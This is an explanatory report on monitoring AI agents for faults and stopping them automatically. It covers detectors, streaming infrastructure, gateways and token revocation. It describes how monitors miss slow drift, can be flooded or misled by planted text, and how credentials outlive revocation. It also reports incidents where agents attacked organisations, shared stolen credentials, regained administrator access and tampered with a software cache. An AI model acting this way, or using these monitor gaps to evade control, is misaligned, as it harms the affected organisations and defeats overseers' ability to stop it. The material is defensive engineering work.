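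*What Changed?* (2026) found the same weakness in standard detectors on synthetic streams of 20,000 events. Once calibrated, some raised no false alarms on unchanging streams, but they still raised alarms when the inputs changed and the underlying rule did not. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) therefore proposes a baseline that depends on the type of task and on what has already happened in the run. If the baseline adjusts itself to recent behaviour, a slow fault could become part of what the monitor treats as normal.

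Events also depend on each other. If one supplier changes banks and sends five invoices, the checker flags all five for the same reason. CUSUM adds 16.1 units and raises an alert, although the five flags are only one piece of evidence. Counting each changed account once would fix this case, but an agent's steps depend on each other in many less obvious ways.

Faults may also be new. A CUSUM set up for a rate of 25% works poorly on a fault that produces a rate of 5%, because the average score is then −0.10 and the total keeps falling back to zero. It would raise an alert only when several flags happened to fall close together, which would probably take hundreds of payments. *Many Steps into One* cites earlier work in which a wrongly specified CUSUM can take longer to detect a fault than to raise a false alarm. A company can run several totals side by side, each set up for a different size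 of fault, but each one adds false alarms.

### Experiments with language-model agents

Researchers have begun to test early detection directly on agents. Most try to predict whether the agent will fail at its task, which overlaps only partly with harm. Failure can mean deleting customer records while tidying up a database, which is harmful, or giving up on the task, which usually is not.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that handles dependent events. A second model scores the agent's progress after every step. The method estimates from past runs how much more likely the whole sequence of scores is in a failing run than in a successful one, so it doesn't need to treat the scores as independent. It sets the alarm threshold using the highest value of this ratio that each successful run reached at any step, so the false-alarm rate covers the whole run,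 however often the monitor checks. On a set of mathematics problems, with false alarms allowed in 30% of successful runs, the method flagged failing runs after 5.5 steps on average, compared with at least 6.8 for the alternatives.

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small neural network on past runs that succeeded or failed, and updates the network's estimate of the risk after each step. The paper tests this method on four benchmarks, including web browsing and customer service. On three of them, some older detectors caught 81–100% of failures, but mostly just before the run ended.

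*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* uses CUSUM. Its monitor learns from healthy runs to predict the agent's next step, then adds up how far each actual step differs from the prediction. It needs no examples of faults, so in principle it can catch new kinds. It still misses a slow drift away from the goal, because each step looks much like the one before.

*SafetyDrift* (2026) uses the run so far to estimate how likely the agent is to eventually violate a safety rule. A simpler monitor that searched each step for suspicious patterns caught only 44.7% of violations, because it could not react until the agent called a dangerous tool.

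| Monitor | Failures or violations caught | False alarms among good runs | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadhuka and colleagues | 78% (question answering) | 31% | 5.5 steps on average (mathematics) |
| Huang and colleagues | 56–93%, by benchmark | 10% allowed | Step 13 of 20 in one failed run |
| *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* | 54% | 17% | One step after onset in its plotted examples |
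| *SafetyDrift* | 94.7% | 11.8% | 3.7 steps of warning |

The four monitors were tested on different tasks, so the table can't show which is best. But all of these false-alarm rates are high for everyday use. They are rates per run, while the CUSUM calculation uses a rate per event. For a run of 20 actions, a rate of 10% per run is about one false alarm per 200 actions, which is 50 times the rate of one per 10,000.

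If only 1% of runs fail and a monitor flags 10% of good runs, about one in 11 of its alerts will be correct, even if it catches every failure. Naagarajan and Streif conclude that a monitor like theirs should rank runs for review, not replace the review. Ranking is sensible for a batch process, but it gives up most of the monitor's speed.

Weak evidence is one reason these monitors do so much worse than the payment example. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applies the delay formula to the moment when a language model starts to make things up. With one false alarm per 100 tokens (words or parts of words), the theoretical minimum delay was 1.3 tokens. Itkin's learned version of CUSUM caught fewer than a third of the errors, and took 11–13 tokens to catch those. Counting the misses, the delay was 56–66 tokens. Itkin attributes much of the gap to the detector's score,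 which captured less than a quarter of the information in the data. The study looked at errors in text rather than actions, but the 15-payment delay for the payables agent may also be too low, because it assumes a very informative checker.

Many agent failures also end too quickly for evidence to build up. In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected about 2,300 runs and marked the decisive error in each failed run, meaning the step that, if corrected, would have prevented the failure. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* tested its monitor on 1,882 of these runs. The monitor caught only 4.8% of the failures when set to allow false alarms in 5% of healthy runs. Of the failed runs, 61% ended within three steps of the decisive error.

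Zhang and colleagues instead trained a model to read the run so far and decide at every step whether to continue or raise an alarm. It estimated the error's location three times more closely than the best commercial model they tested. A model that can interpret the content of a step can sometimes detect a fault from that step alone, so it has less need to wait for later steps.

Changing the agent's underlying model can make a monitor's calibration invalid. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, a monitor moved from one model to another without recalibration raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs and ranked failures no better than chance. It worked well again after recalibration on the new model. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reported a similar result for long conversations, where CUSUM rules developed on one model caught 6 of 18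 drifting conversations on a second model and 1 of 18 on a third.

*When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) trains its monitor on past runs with known outcomes. According to the paper, the monitor may need refitting for a new agent or a new field of work. Sadhuka and colleagues found that a few hundred past runs were enough for their method. A busy company could collect that many in a day, but someone still has to work out which runs succeeded, and the monitor is least reliable during that time, when the agent is still unfamiliar.

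Fixed checks avoid much of this trouble. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* compared its monitor with short programs that recalculate the agent's stated total from the data it received and confirm that it made every required tool call. Together, these programs caught 96% of failures, with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. Their author wrote them after looking at failures in those same runs, but on 120 new runs they still caught 93%, with no false alarms in 64 healthy ones. They also worked unchanged on a different model.

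Seeing no false alarms in 127 healthy runs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 2%, or 20 per 1,000 healthy runs. Checks like these also work only where somebody can write down in advance what a correct run must contain, which is much easier for an invoice total than for a judgement about whether a supplier is genuine.

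## How is an alert raised in under a minute?

In the payment example, a CUSUM monitor needed about 15 payments, or 46 seconds, to tell that the fault was present. If the company wants an alert within a minute of the fault's start, only 14 seconds remain for recording each payment, moving the record to the monitor, checking it and notifying somebody. The company could divide them like this (the figures are invented):

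| Step | What happens | Seconds allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Emission | A gateway between the agent and the bank writes the event | 0.5 |
| Queue | A durable queue stores the event and passes it on | 0.5 |
| Waiting | The stream processor waits for events that are running late | 5 |
| Check | A rule updates the agent's running total, and a model looks at unclear cases | 3 |
| Alert | The message reaches a phone, or the program that stops the agent | 5 |

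Most of these steps normally take a fraction of a second, so the allowances are mainly for busy periods. When a single payment is conclusive, the alert could go out within 14 seconds of the payment, or within 9 seconds if the rule doesn't depend on other events that may arrive late.

The alert also has to go somewhere that people have agreed to watch. Knight Capital's 97 emails arrived promptly, well before the market opened.

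### Why the gateway should write the record

A tool gateway is a program that sits between the agent and its tools. To submit a transfer, the payables agent sends a request to the gateway. The gateway writes an event, passes the request to the bank, and writes a second event when the bank responds. If it wrote only the second event, a transfer that took ten minutes would be invisible until it finished.

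Common logging software often works in this slower way. OpenTelemetry's batch processor, a standard component for exporting such records, receives each record when a step ends and by default sends a batch every five seconds, which could take up more than a third of the 14 seconds. The processor also drops new records once 2,048 are waiting, which is most likely to happen when an agent is acting unusually fast.

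The agent could write its own log instead, but then whatever corrupts the agent could also corrupt the evidence. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) describes a defence that asks the agent to report where it got each value it passes to a tool. Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that these reports are not always reliable and that an attacker can influence them, so their system compares the reports with the text the agent has read. For example, it can catch an agent that attributes an account number to the user when that exact number appears in an email. They say such checks reduce the dependence on the agent's reports but don't eliminate it.

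A gateway can record the account number, the amount, the time and the bank's response without asking the model anything. It can't determine why the model chose that account, so any reason in the event is only the agent's claim and should be labeled as one.

The gateway also records only the calls that pass through it. If the agent held the bank credentials, it could call the bank directly and the gateway would record no event, so the company should give the credentials only to the gateway.

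### Keeping events through a crash

The gateway sends each event to a durable queue, which keeps it on disk, usually on several machines, until the monitor has read it. Apache Kafka, a widely used open-source queue, lets the sender attach a key to each event. According to Kafka's documentation, events with the same key go to the same part of the queue, and readers receive them in the order the queue stored them. If the key is the agent's identity, the monitor gets each agent's events in order, even when thousands of agents share the queue.

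A stream processor, such as the open-source Apache Flink, reads from the queue and keeps a small amount of information about each agent. For the payables agent, this might be the CUSUM total, the accounts it has paid recently and the approvals it has received. This only works if each agent has its own identity. If ten agents share one login, the processor combines their totals, and normal activity from nine of them can mask a fault in the tenth.

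That stored information makes a crash more serious. Suppose the processor fails just after the tenth payment in the earlier example, when the total stands at 8.27 against a threshold of 9.21. If the total restarts at zero, the monitor needs about another 46 seconds to gather the same evidence. To avoid this, Flink regularly saves a checkpoint containing the totals and the processor's position in the queue. After a crash, it restores both and rereads the events that came after the checkpoint. If the restart takes 30 seconds, the alert will still miss its deadline. A company that can't accept this needs a second processor already running.

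Events can also arrive twice. Kafka's documentation describes its default guarantee as at-least-once delivery. If the gateway sends an event and hears nothing back, it sends the event again, and the queue may then hold two copies. Two flagged payments with two copies each would look like four flags, add 12.9 to the CUSUM total and raise a false alarm. The processor can prevent this by ignoring any event whose call number it has already seen. (Two payments of the same invoice with different call numbers are a real double payment, and the monitor should count both.)

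### Waiting for late events

*The Dataflow Model* (Akidau, Bradshaw and colleagues at Google, 2015) separates event time, when something happened, from processing time, when the system observes it. The difference matters most after an interruption. If the link between the gateway and the queue fails for half an hour, 600 payment events may arrive within a few seconds once it recovers. A monitor that used processing time would report a burst of payments, even though the event times show that the agent had been making its usual 20 a minute.

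The processor counts payments per minute by grouping events into time windows. A fixed window covers a set minute, such as 09:12 to 09:13, while a sliding window always covers the last 60 seconds. Sliding windows are usually better for limiting an agent's speed, because a burst of payments can be split between two fixed windows. If the limit is 30 payments a minute, an agent could make 28 in the last half of one minute and 28 in the first half of the next, for a total of 56 in 60 seconds, without exceeding the limit in either fixed window.

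The processor also determines when a window is complete, using a watermark, which is its estimate of the time up to which all events have arrived. Flink's documentation describes a simple version that subtracts a fixed allowance from the latest event time. With an allowance of five seconds, an event stamped 09:13:05 moves the watermark to 09:13:00, and the processor closes the window for 09:12. A payment stamped 09:12:58 that arrives after that is late. Flink drops late events by default, which is a poor choice for a security monitor, but a developer can have it send them to a separate stream for checking.

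For some rules, the processor can raise an alert without waiting for late events. If the limit is 30 payments a minute, it can do so as soon as the 31st payment for that minute arrives, because late events could only increase the count. Akidau and colleagues make a similar point about a Google system that detected spikes in web searches. If it produced output only at set points in the stream, it would in effect be processing small batches, with extra delay.

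A rule that detects a missing record has to wait before raising an alert, because the record may only be late. For example, if every payment needs an approval and a separate application records the approvals, an approved payment looks unapproved until its record arrives. The table assumes that all 1,200 payments an hour normally have approvals, and that a fault makes five unapproved payments a minute. The arrival rates are invented.

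| Wait for the approval record | Approval records that have arrived | False alarms per hour | Extra wrong payments during the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 90% | 120 | 0.2 |
| 5 seconds | 99% | 12 | 0.4 |
| 30 seconds | 99.9% | 1.2 | 2.5 |

The 30-second wait looks best, and it still fits within a minute because one unapproved payment is enough evidence. But one false alarm an hour is a lot for the person on call. The Dataflow model allows a system to publish an early result and correct it later, so the monitor could put the payment on a list after five seconds and page someone only after 30. A better solution is to avoid the wait by requiring the agent to include the approval number in its payment request, so that the gateway can look up the approval and record the payment and the approval in one event.

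Akidau and colleagues note that a single slow record can also hold back a watermark for the whole system. According to Flink's documentation, a step with several inputs takes its watermark from the slowest one, so an approval application that sends nothing overnight can stop the watermark from advancing for every payment. Flink can ignore an input that has been silent for a set time, but it would then also ignore a broken one, which is one reason to have each source send a regular heartbeat message.

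### A fast processor with a slow source

A company without a gateway may take its events from the audit logs of its cloud and office software. The providers document how late those events can arrive. The figures in the last column are for an agent that takes 20 actions a minute.

| Log | What it records | Documented delivery | Actions before the record arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS CloudTrail | Calls to Amazon's cloud services | About 5 minutes on average | 100 |
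| Amazon VPC Flow Logs | Network connections | Up to 10 minutes of collection by default, then about 5 minutes to Amazon's log service | Up to 300 |
| Microsoft Purview Audit | Email, files and Teams | Typically 60–90 minutes | 1,200–1,800 |
| Amazon S3 server access logs | Requests to stored files | Mostly within a few hours | Thousands |

Google's help page for Workspace, its office software, lists a separate lag for each log, from minutes to hours. Amazon and Microsoft don't guarantee their lag times, and Amazon warns that some S3 access records may never arrive.

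A stream processor that took its events from Purview would typically raise an alert more than an hour after the first harmful action, even if it analyzed the events instantly. The hourly review in the first payment example raised one after 53 minutes. The streaming delay is easy to miss because a dashboard that measures only the processor's own speed will show a few milliseconds. The company should measure the time from when an action occurs to when the alert is raised.

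These logs are still useful to a company that has a gateway. The provider writes them, not the company or its agent, so the company can compare them with the gateway's record. An action that appears in the provider's log but not in the gateway's bypassed the gateway.

### What rules about past events can catch

The checks that need the least computation are fixed rules that look at one event, such as a maximum payment. But many harmful actions look harmless on their own. A transfer may be wrong because of where the account number came from, and a deletion may be wrong because nobody approved it.

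*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tests rules about an agent's earlier actions. The rules are written in a formal logic that existing software can check automatically. A rule can require that an approval for a particular file came before its deletion, that a user gave consent within the last 24 hours, or that a payee came from a trusted source. Because the logic can't represent the meaning of free text, a rule can confirm that an approval exists but not that the approver understood the request.

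Kekatos and colleagues applied five general rules to recorded runs from two sets of attacks on agents. The rules flagged 71.8% of the attacks in one set and 70.1% of the successful attacks in the other, but they also flagged 29.3% of 123 normal runs. In banking tasks, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of normal runs, so the company would learn very little from an alert there.

Much of this is because the recordings contain no timestamps and rarely any approvals, so a rule that required approval before a payment flagged nearly every payment. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that such rules add value only when the record contains trustworthy history, and they propose a standard event with twelve fields. Three independent rule checkers flagged the same 347 of the 483 attacks in the first set, so for the payables agent, the gateway's record matters more than the choice of rule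 software.

Even a good history is open to attack. When an attacker planted one line, a simple check of where a value came from missed 94–99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Tying the value to the specific lookup that produced it fixed the problem without extra false alarms. The test also treated "ack" as a sign of approval, although those letters appear in the names of unrelated Slack tools. After the team corrected this and a similar mistake, detection rose from 61.6% to 70.1%.

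The timing of the flags was only moderately useful. In the set with a 70.1% detection rate, the rules raised a flag before the final harmful call in 52.4% of attacks, usually only one call earlier. In another 17.7%, they raised it at the harmful call itself, which is too late if the monitor only watches.

### Sending only the unclear cases to a model

A language model can check whether a payment fits the user's request, but it takes far longer than a fixed rule. Tiered checking applies fast checks to every event and uses the model only when those checks are inconclusive. Anthropic reduced the computation its classifiers need in much the same way.

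Agent-Sentry checks actions in three tiers. First, a small statistical classifier uses the order of the agent's actions and where their values came from. If the result is uncertain, a second tier checks whether sensitive values, such as account numbers, appear on a list from earlier good runs. A language model then judges the cases that are still unresolved. Agent-Sentry runs before an action executes and can block it, but a monitor could use the same tiers to decide when to raise an alert.

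Sequeira and Iqbal report that each call to the judge took 1.2 seconds on average, and the full system used the judge for 3.1% of action decisions.

| Arrangement | Decisions that reach the judge | Average time added per run |
|---|---|---|
| First two tiers only | 0 | Less than 0.01 seconds |
| All three tiers | 3.1% | 0.073 seconds |
| Judge on every action | 100% | 2.40 seconds |

The last figure is twice the time of one call because an average run in the test contained two actions. The judge was Qwen 3.5-35B, a mid-sized open model, running on two high-end graphics processors. The researchers replayed 5,380 recorded runs from seven kinds of agent, so no live agent was waiting for the answers. The system blocked 96.8% of attacks and let 96.4% of good runs through.

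Almost no run would have a delay close to the 0.073-second average. The check would add a few milliseconds to most runs and over a second to a few. The three seconds allowed for the check in the payment example must be long enough for those slower runs. The share of decisions sent to the judge also depends on the agent's work, and was 15% for a shopping agent.

The saving matters more when agents take more actions. If a company's agents take a million actions a day, or about 12 a second, judging every action would keep about 14 calls running at once. Judging only 3.1% of them would keep a single copy of the judge busy less than half the time. With too few copies, actions would queue, and the delay would keep growing while the agents stayed busy.

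These results got much worse on unfamiliar work. When the researchers trained the system on their own runs and tested it on runs from older benchmarks, it still blocked 90.9% of attacks but let through only 64.4% of good runs. Unfamiliar actions are also more likely to go to the judge, so checking a new agent would probably take longer as well as cause more false alarms. On its own, the judge blocked 95.4% of attacks with carefully tuned instructions and 75.5% with a basic version.

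Sequeira and Iqbal also say that the judge won't reliably stop a fake invoice that looks like a real one except for the attacker's account number. That is almost exactly the fraud in the payment example. A new account number should therefore lead to a phone call to the supplier, whatever the judge's verdict.

### Models that read a log as it arrives

A model could also follow the whole log and look for problems nobody has written a rule for. Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents*, tested this on 34 monitoring tasks from DevOps-Gym, a benchmark of software operations, where models had to identify faults such as memory leaks. The logs came from ordinary applications rather than AI agents, but the problem of keeping up with the log is the same.

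Normally a model reads, thinks and answers in turn, so new lines pile up while it thinks. The researchers let the model read new lines while it thinks about earlier ones. The table shows the results for the larger of their two models, with percentages converted into numbers of tasks.

| Method | Correct answers, of 34 | Average share of the log seen before answering |
|---|---|---|
| Read everything, then answer | 21 | 100% |
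| Read and think at the same time | 19 | 55% |
| Think after each piece, with an early answer allowed | 16 | 59% |
| Decide for each piece whether to think about it or skip it | 9 | 66% |

When the model read and thought at the same time, it answered after about half of the log and got two fewer of the 34 tasks right (55.88% against 61.76%), a gap that could easily be chance. The speed advantage is more convincing, since the smaller model also answered after less than half of the log and got only two fewer right.

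Skipping did badly with both models, which points to a risk in tiered checking. A slow memory leak may show up as many lines that each look normal, so a first check that discards such lines may lose the evidence. Tiered checking is safer when the first tier includes every event in its running totals and decides only which events need a closer look immediately.

Falling behind the live log was even more harmful. The larger model did so, and got fewer than 10% of the tasks right, until the researchers told it to ignore unrelated issues and keep its reasoning short. A company that uses a model this way needs an alert for when the oldest unread event gets too old, because anyone who can fill the log with distracting text may be able to slow the monitor down.

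### Noticing that the monitor has stopped

A failed monitor looks the same as one with nothing to report, because neither sends alerts. The simplest protection is a heartbeat, a small event that each gateway sends at a regular interval, such as every ten seconds. If a separate program receives no heartbeat for 30 seconds, it alerts someone. This program must run outside the monitor, or the two could fail together. Some products check much less often. GitHub's documentation describes a health check of its audit-log stream every 24 hours, so a stream could be down for most of a day before its owner receives an email.

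A heartbeat shows that events can get through, but not that the rules work. To test the rules, the company can have a dummy agent request a payment to a forbidden account every five minutes. The gateway records the request but doesn't pass it to the bank. If the alert doesn't appear within a minute, something between the gateway and the phone is broken. The test also lets the company measure its detection delay continuously. Testing the CUSUM rule would take a series of flagged payments from the dummy agent.

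Both checks can succeed while the monitor misses a whole category of real activity. A coverage count can reveal this by comparing the number of actions taken with the number the monitor checked. If the bank's statement shows 1,200 payments in an hour and the monitor checked 1,140, 60 went unchecked or are late. The company should compare the counts separately for each agent and each route, since the monitor can miss a small route entirely without changing the total much.

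Anthropic discovered a gap of this kind in 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test the models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the account in Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they produced around 133 million exchanges, or roughly 400,000 a day. These were mostly conversations, not agents acting through tools, but a monitor of agents could fail in the same way.

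A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging. Anthropic's plan for protecting these models lists real-time classifiers and offline monitoring as separate layers. Separate layers protect much less when one setting can turn off both a check and the records that would reveal the problem.

A heartbeat would not have revealed the gap, because the classifiers were still working on other traffic. A test message would have revealed it only if somebody had sent one through the contractors' platforms. A coverage count would have shown about 400,000 exchanges a day and no recorded checks, but only if it included those platforms. That was unlikely, because Anthropic had not considered them as a source of risk in its February report, according to The Next Web. It is therefore best to take the total number of exchanges from a system that all traffic must use, such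 as the servers that run the model. Staff can then investigate any difference between that total and the number of recorded checks without knowing in advance where it comes from.

Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it could search them later. A model reviewed every message sent by people and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but says the discovery makes other unknown gaps of this kind more likely. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) also notes that the company revised its earlier risk rating for the worse.

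In a second incident on the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the information came from an outside tip.

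The Risk Report argues that risk is low partly because Anthropic's automated monitoring of stored transcripts would reveal a badly misbehaving model. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts this, because the company missed its agents' attacks on real organisations until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. The objection is fair, although those attacks happened during evaluations and Anthropic has since widened its monitoring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, says that offline monitoring now covers most other internal use of its most advanced agents. The company is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

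## How is an agent stopped automatically once an alert is raised?

In the payment example, a program that stopped the agent 30 seconds after the alert limited the damage to about 8 wrong payments, compared with 180 when a person stopped it. Those figures assume that a single command stops everything. A working agent usually has several parts, and some of them can keep making payments after the agent's main program has ended.

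### What has to stop, and in what order

| Order | What to stop | How | What happens if the company misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New actions | The gateway refuses every request from the agent and its sub-agents | The agent keeps paying while staff work through the other steps |
| 2 | Restarts | Switch off the schedule and any automatic retry | The scheduler treats the stop as a crash and starts a new copy |
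| 3 | Queued actions | Cancel payments waiting in the company's queue or at the bank | They go out later, with no agent running |
| 4 | The running process and its sub-agents (agents it has started to share the work) | Pause them all and save their memory | A sub-agent finishes its share of the invoices |
| 5 | Credentials | Revoke every credential the agent holds, has created or has passed on | Another program carries on with a copy |

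The gateway block comes first because it is the fastest step and the easiest to undo. Pausing the process instead of killing it preserves evidence for the person who judges the alert. A program can do all of this far faster than a person following a checklist, and AWS's *Revoke user access* recommends automating Amazon's procedure for cutting off a compromised user.

The last step can take days. OpenAI began stopping its test runs on 19 July and had blocked new launches of the test by the next day. By 23 July it believed it had shut down all work using the same family of models, but it later found one more version still running and stopped it on 29 July.

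Copied credentials are harder to contain when agents share information. On 11 July, agents posted Hugging Face's credentials to their message board 26 minutes after the first agent obtained data from a production machine. Stopping that agent an hour later would have left the credentials available to all the others. On 19 July, other agents regained administrator access using material that included a signing key, which is used to make new tokens. An agent with that key can make more tokens after the existing ones are cancelled, so the company has to replace the key as well.

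Restarting a machine can also bring back the harm. OpenAI found that an agent had replaced a trusted software image in the package server's cache with one of its own. If the test system had then created or restarted a machine from that image, the machine could have run the agent's code. OpenAI found no evidence that this happened.

### Why a revoked credential can go on working

An agent usually proves its identity with an access token, a string of text that it sends with each request. Many tokens are self-contained, with the expiry time and permissions written into the token and protected by a digital signature. The bank's server can check the signature without contacting the identity service that issued the token. This is fast, but it doesn't detect whether somebody has revoked the agent's access.

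The agent often also has a refresh token, which it uses to get a new access token when the old one expires. Revoking the refresh token prevents renewal but may leave the current access token working. In Microsoft's identity service, an access token can keep working for up to 90 minutes after an administrator disables the account, according to *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026) by the security company ERNW.

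Suppose the payables agent's access token lasts 60 minutes and the company revokes the agent's access at a random moment. The token keeps working for another 30 minutes on average, long enough for 150 more wrong payments, or 300 in the worst case. With the 8 made before the stop, the average total is 158, nearly as many as the 180 with a human response.

Some tokens last much longer. On 9 July, OpenAI's package server issued its agents anonymous tokens that were valid for a year, so waiting for them to expire would be too slow a way to respond to an alert.

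### Faster ways to withdraw access

The table compares the main options at the usual 5 wrong payments a minute. The times for pushed signals come from Microsoft's services, and a bank's times could differ.

| Method | When the payments stop | Wrong payments after revocation |
|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token, checked locally | When it expires | 150 on average, up to 300 |
| 5-minute token, checked locally | When it expires | About 12 on average, up to 25 |
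| Central check on each action | At the next payment | About 0 |
| Token revocation request | At the next payment if the bank checks centrally, otherwise when the token expires | About 0, or 150 on average |
| Pushed revocation signal | Often 10–40 seconds, documented as up to 15 minutes | 1–3, up to 75 |
| Gateway block | At the next payment | About 0 |

**Short-lived tokens** need no new communication between the bank and the identity service. But an agent with a 5-minute token has to renew it 12 times an hour, and the agent stops working if the identity service is down for longer than the token lasts. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* says the company tried shorter lifetimes and found they "degrade user experiences and reliability without eliminating risks". That experience came largely from office software, so it may apply less to an agent, which can renew a token without interrupting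 anybody.

With **a central check**, the bank's server queries the identity service each time the agent uses its token, to confirm that the token is still valid. OAuth, a widely used standard for giving software access to other systems, calls this token introspection. ERNW reports that Microsoft doesn't offer it because an extra request for every call would be too expensive at its scale. The payables agent would need only one check every three seconds, so an immediate stop would add little load. However, the bank would have to support token introspection, and an outage at the identity service would block legitimate payments too.

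**A revocation request** tells the identity service to cancel a token. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), the standard also known as RFC 7009, requires support for cancelling refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. It states that cancellation is immediate, but also that the cancellation may reach some servers later than others, and it gives no maximum delay.

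The standard has two other limitations for an emergency stop. The identity service returns the same success code whether it has cancelled a token or received an invalid one, so a program that sends the wrong string could report a successful stop while the agent keeps making payments. The request must also come from the client that received the token, which is awkward if that client is the agent's own software. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes letting a security tool ask the service to cancel all of a user's tokens at once, but it is still a draft.

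**A pushed signal** notifies the services that accept the token that access has been revoked. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines messages for this, such as "session revoked" and "credential change", intended for "human or robotic users". The sender can include the time of the revocation, so the receiver can measure how late the message arrived. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) specifies the minimum features that different companies' products need to exchange such messages.

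ERNW measured how quickly Microsoft's version works by triggering a revocation and trying the token every ten seconds until the service rejected it. SharePoint and Teams mostly rejected it within 10–40 seconds. Exchange, the email service, often took up to 5 minutes. Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach many of these services, took from a few seconds to several minutes. These figures are rough because ERNW made only three measurements for each combination of service and event.

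The limited coverage of pushed revocation is a bigger problem than its speed. Of the 740 Microsoft resources whose tokens ERNW could inspect, 33 supported it. Programs also have to request tokens that support pushed revocation, and Microsoft's own programs often didn't. An attacker with a stolen refresh token could request an ordinary access token instead, unless the company has tied the refresh token to a device.

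Software identities, which an agent is likely to use, get less protection than people. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, pushed revocation for them covers only requests to Microsoft Graph and excludes managed identities, whose credentials Microsoft's cloud handles. It may not always work even for Graph requests. In michev.info's *Some ramblings around Continuous access evaluation, support for Graph and service principals*, a tester deleted a software identity and could still make requests for up to 24 hours after the token was issued. He suspected a licensing restriction, and this one test doesn't show how common the problem is.

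Microsoft also lets tokens that support pushed revocation last up to 28 hours, and argues that this doesn't weaken security because the signals can end access earlier. ERNW objects that this is true only if the signals cover every relevant event and arrive quickly. The objection seems right for an agent, because if a signal failed to arrive, a 28-hour token would have 14 hours left on average, enough for 4,200 wrong payments. However, only 7 of the 33 resources issued tokens that long, and a company can restore the shorter lifetime by setting a sign-in frequency.

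**A gateway block** avoids most of these difficulties. If only the gateway holds the bank credentials, it can refuse the agent's next payment even if the token hasn't expired. The company should still revoke the credentials in case somebody has copied them. The gateway can't recall a payment it has already passed to the bank.

### How long cloud providers say a change takes

Some cloud providers publish how long an access change takes to spread through their systems. The last column gives the number of wrong actions an agent would take in that time at 5 a minute.

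| Change | Documented time | Further wrong actions |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud: edit an access policy | Typically 2 minutes, potentially 7 or longer | 10, potentially 35 or more |
| Google Cloud: change a group's membership | Typically several minutes, potentially hours or longer | Tens, potentially hundreds or more |
| Microsoft: disable an account, with pushed revocation | Near real time, but up to 15 minutes | Up to 75 |
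| Microsoft: change an access policy or a group's membership | Up to one day, or two hours for some policy updates | Up to 7,200, or 600 |
| AWS: revoke a role's active sessions | Allows about 30 seconds for the change to spread | 2 or 3 |

How quickly an agent loses access depends on the method as well as the provider. Companies often grant access through groups, but removing an agent from its group can be a slow way to stop it. Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* says that group changes take longer to take effect than policy changes, and that removing a member is generally slower than adding one. Microsoft advises administrators to also revoke the user's sessions when they need a group or policy change to take effect immediately.

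On AWS, Amazon's cloud service, a program can take on a "role" and receive temporary credentials, which AWS says last one hour by default and up to 12 hours if the customer chooses. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a button that blocks all current sessions of a role before they expire, along with any that begin in the next 30 seconds or so. Later sessions are unaffected, so an agent whose software automatically requests new credentials could regain access within a minute. To prevent this, the company must also remove the agent's permission to take on the role.

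In ERNW's test, every service always refused tokens from a forbidden network location with no measurable delay. The services already had a copy of the location rule, so they didn't have to wait for a message. A company can use the same approach by setting limits at the gateway in advance, such as a maximum number of payments to new accounts per hour. The gateway can enforce these limits immediately, although changing them during an incident may be slow.

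### When is an automatic stop worth a false alarm?

The main objection to automatic stops is that they do harm when the agent is working properly. Suppliers are paid late, staff must deal with the backlog, and other people may lose access. The AWS button, for example, cuts off everyone using the role, and AWS warns that they may lose unsaved work. Undoing a stop can take longer than making it. Microsoft says that if an administrator disables an account and immediately enables it again, SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognise the change, and Exchange takes 35–40.

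A company can compare the two kinds of harm with a simple rule. Let p be the probability that the alert is real, H the harm expected while a person decides, and C the cost of a needless stop. An automatic stop is worthwhile when:

**p × H > (1 − p) × C**

This is the same as requiring p to be greater than C / (C + H).

In the payment example, having a person stop the agent instead of a program adds 34.5 minutes, or about 172 more wrong payments. Suppose the company recovers most of the money and loses £100 on each one, so that H is about £17,250. If a needless stop costs £2,000, the program should stop the agent whenever the alert has more than a 10.4% chance of being real.

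That chance depends on the monitor's threshold and on how often faults occur. Suppose one real fault occurs every 30 days. At the lower of the two CUSUM thresholds from earlier, the monitor raises about 86 false alarms in that time, and at the higher one it raises slightly fewer than one.

| Alert | Chance that it is real | Expected harm from waiting | Expected cost of a needless stop | Stop automatically? |
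|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total reaches 9.21 | 1.1% | £200 | £1,980 | No |
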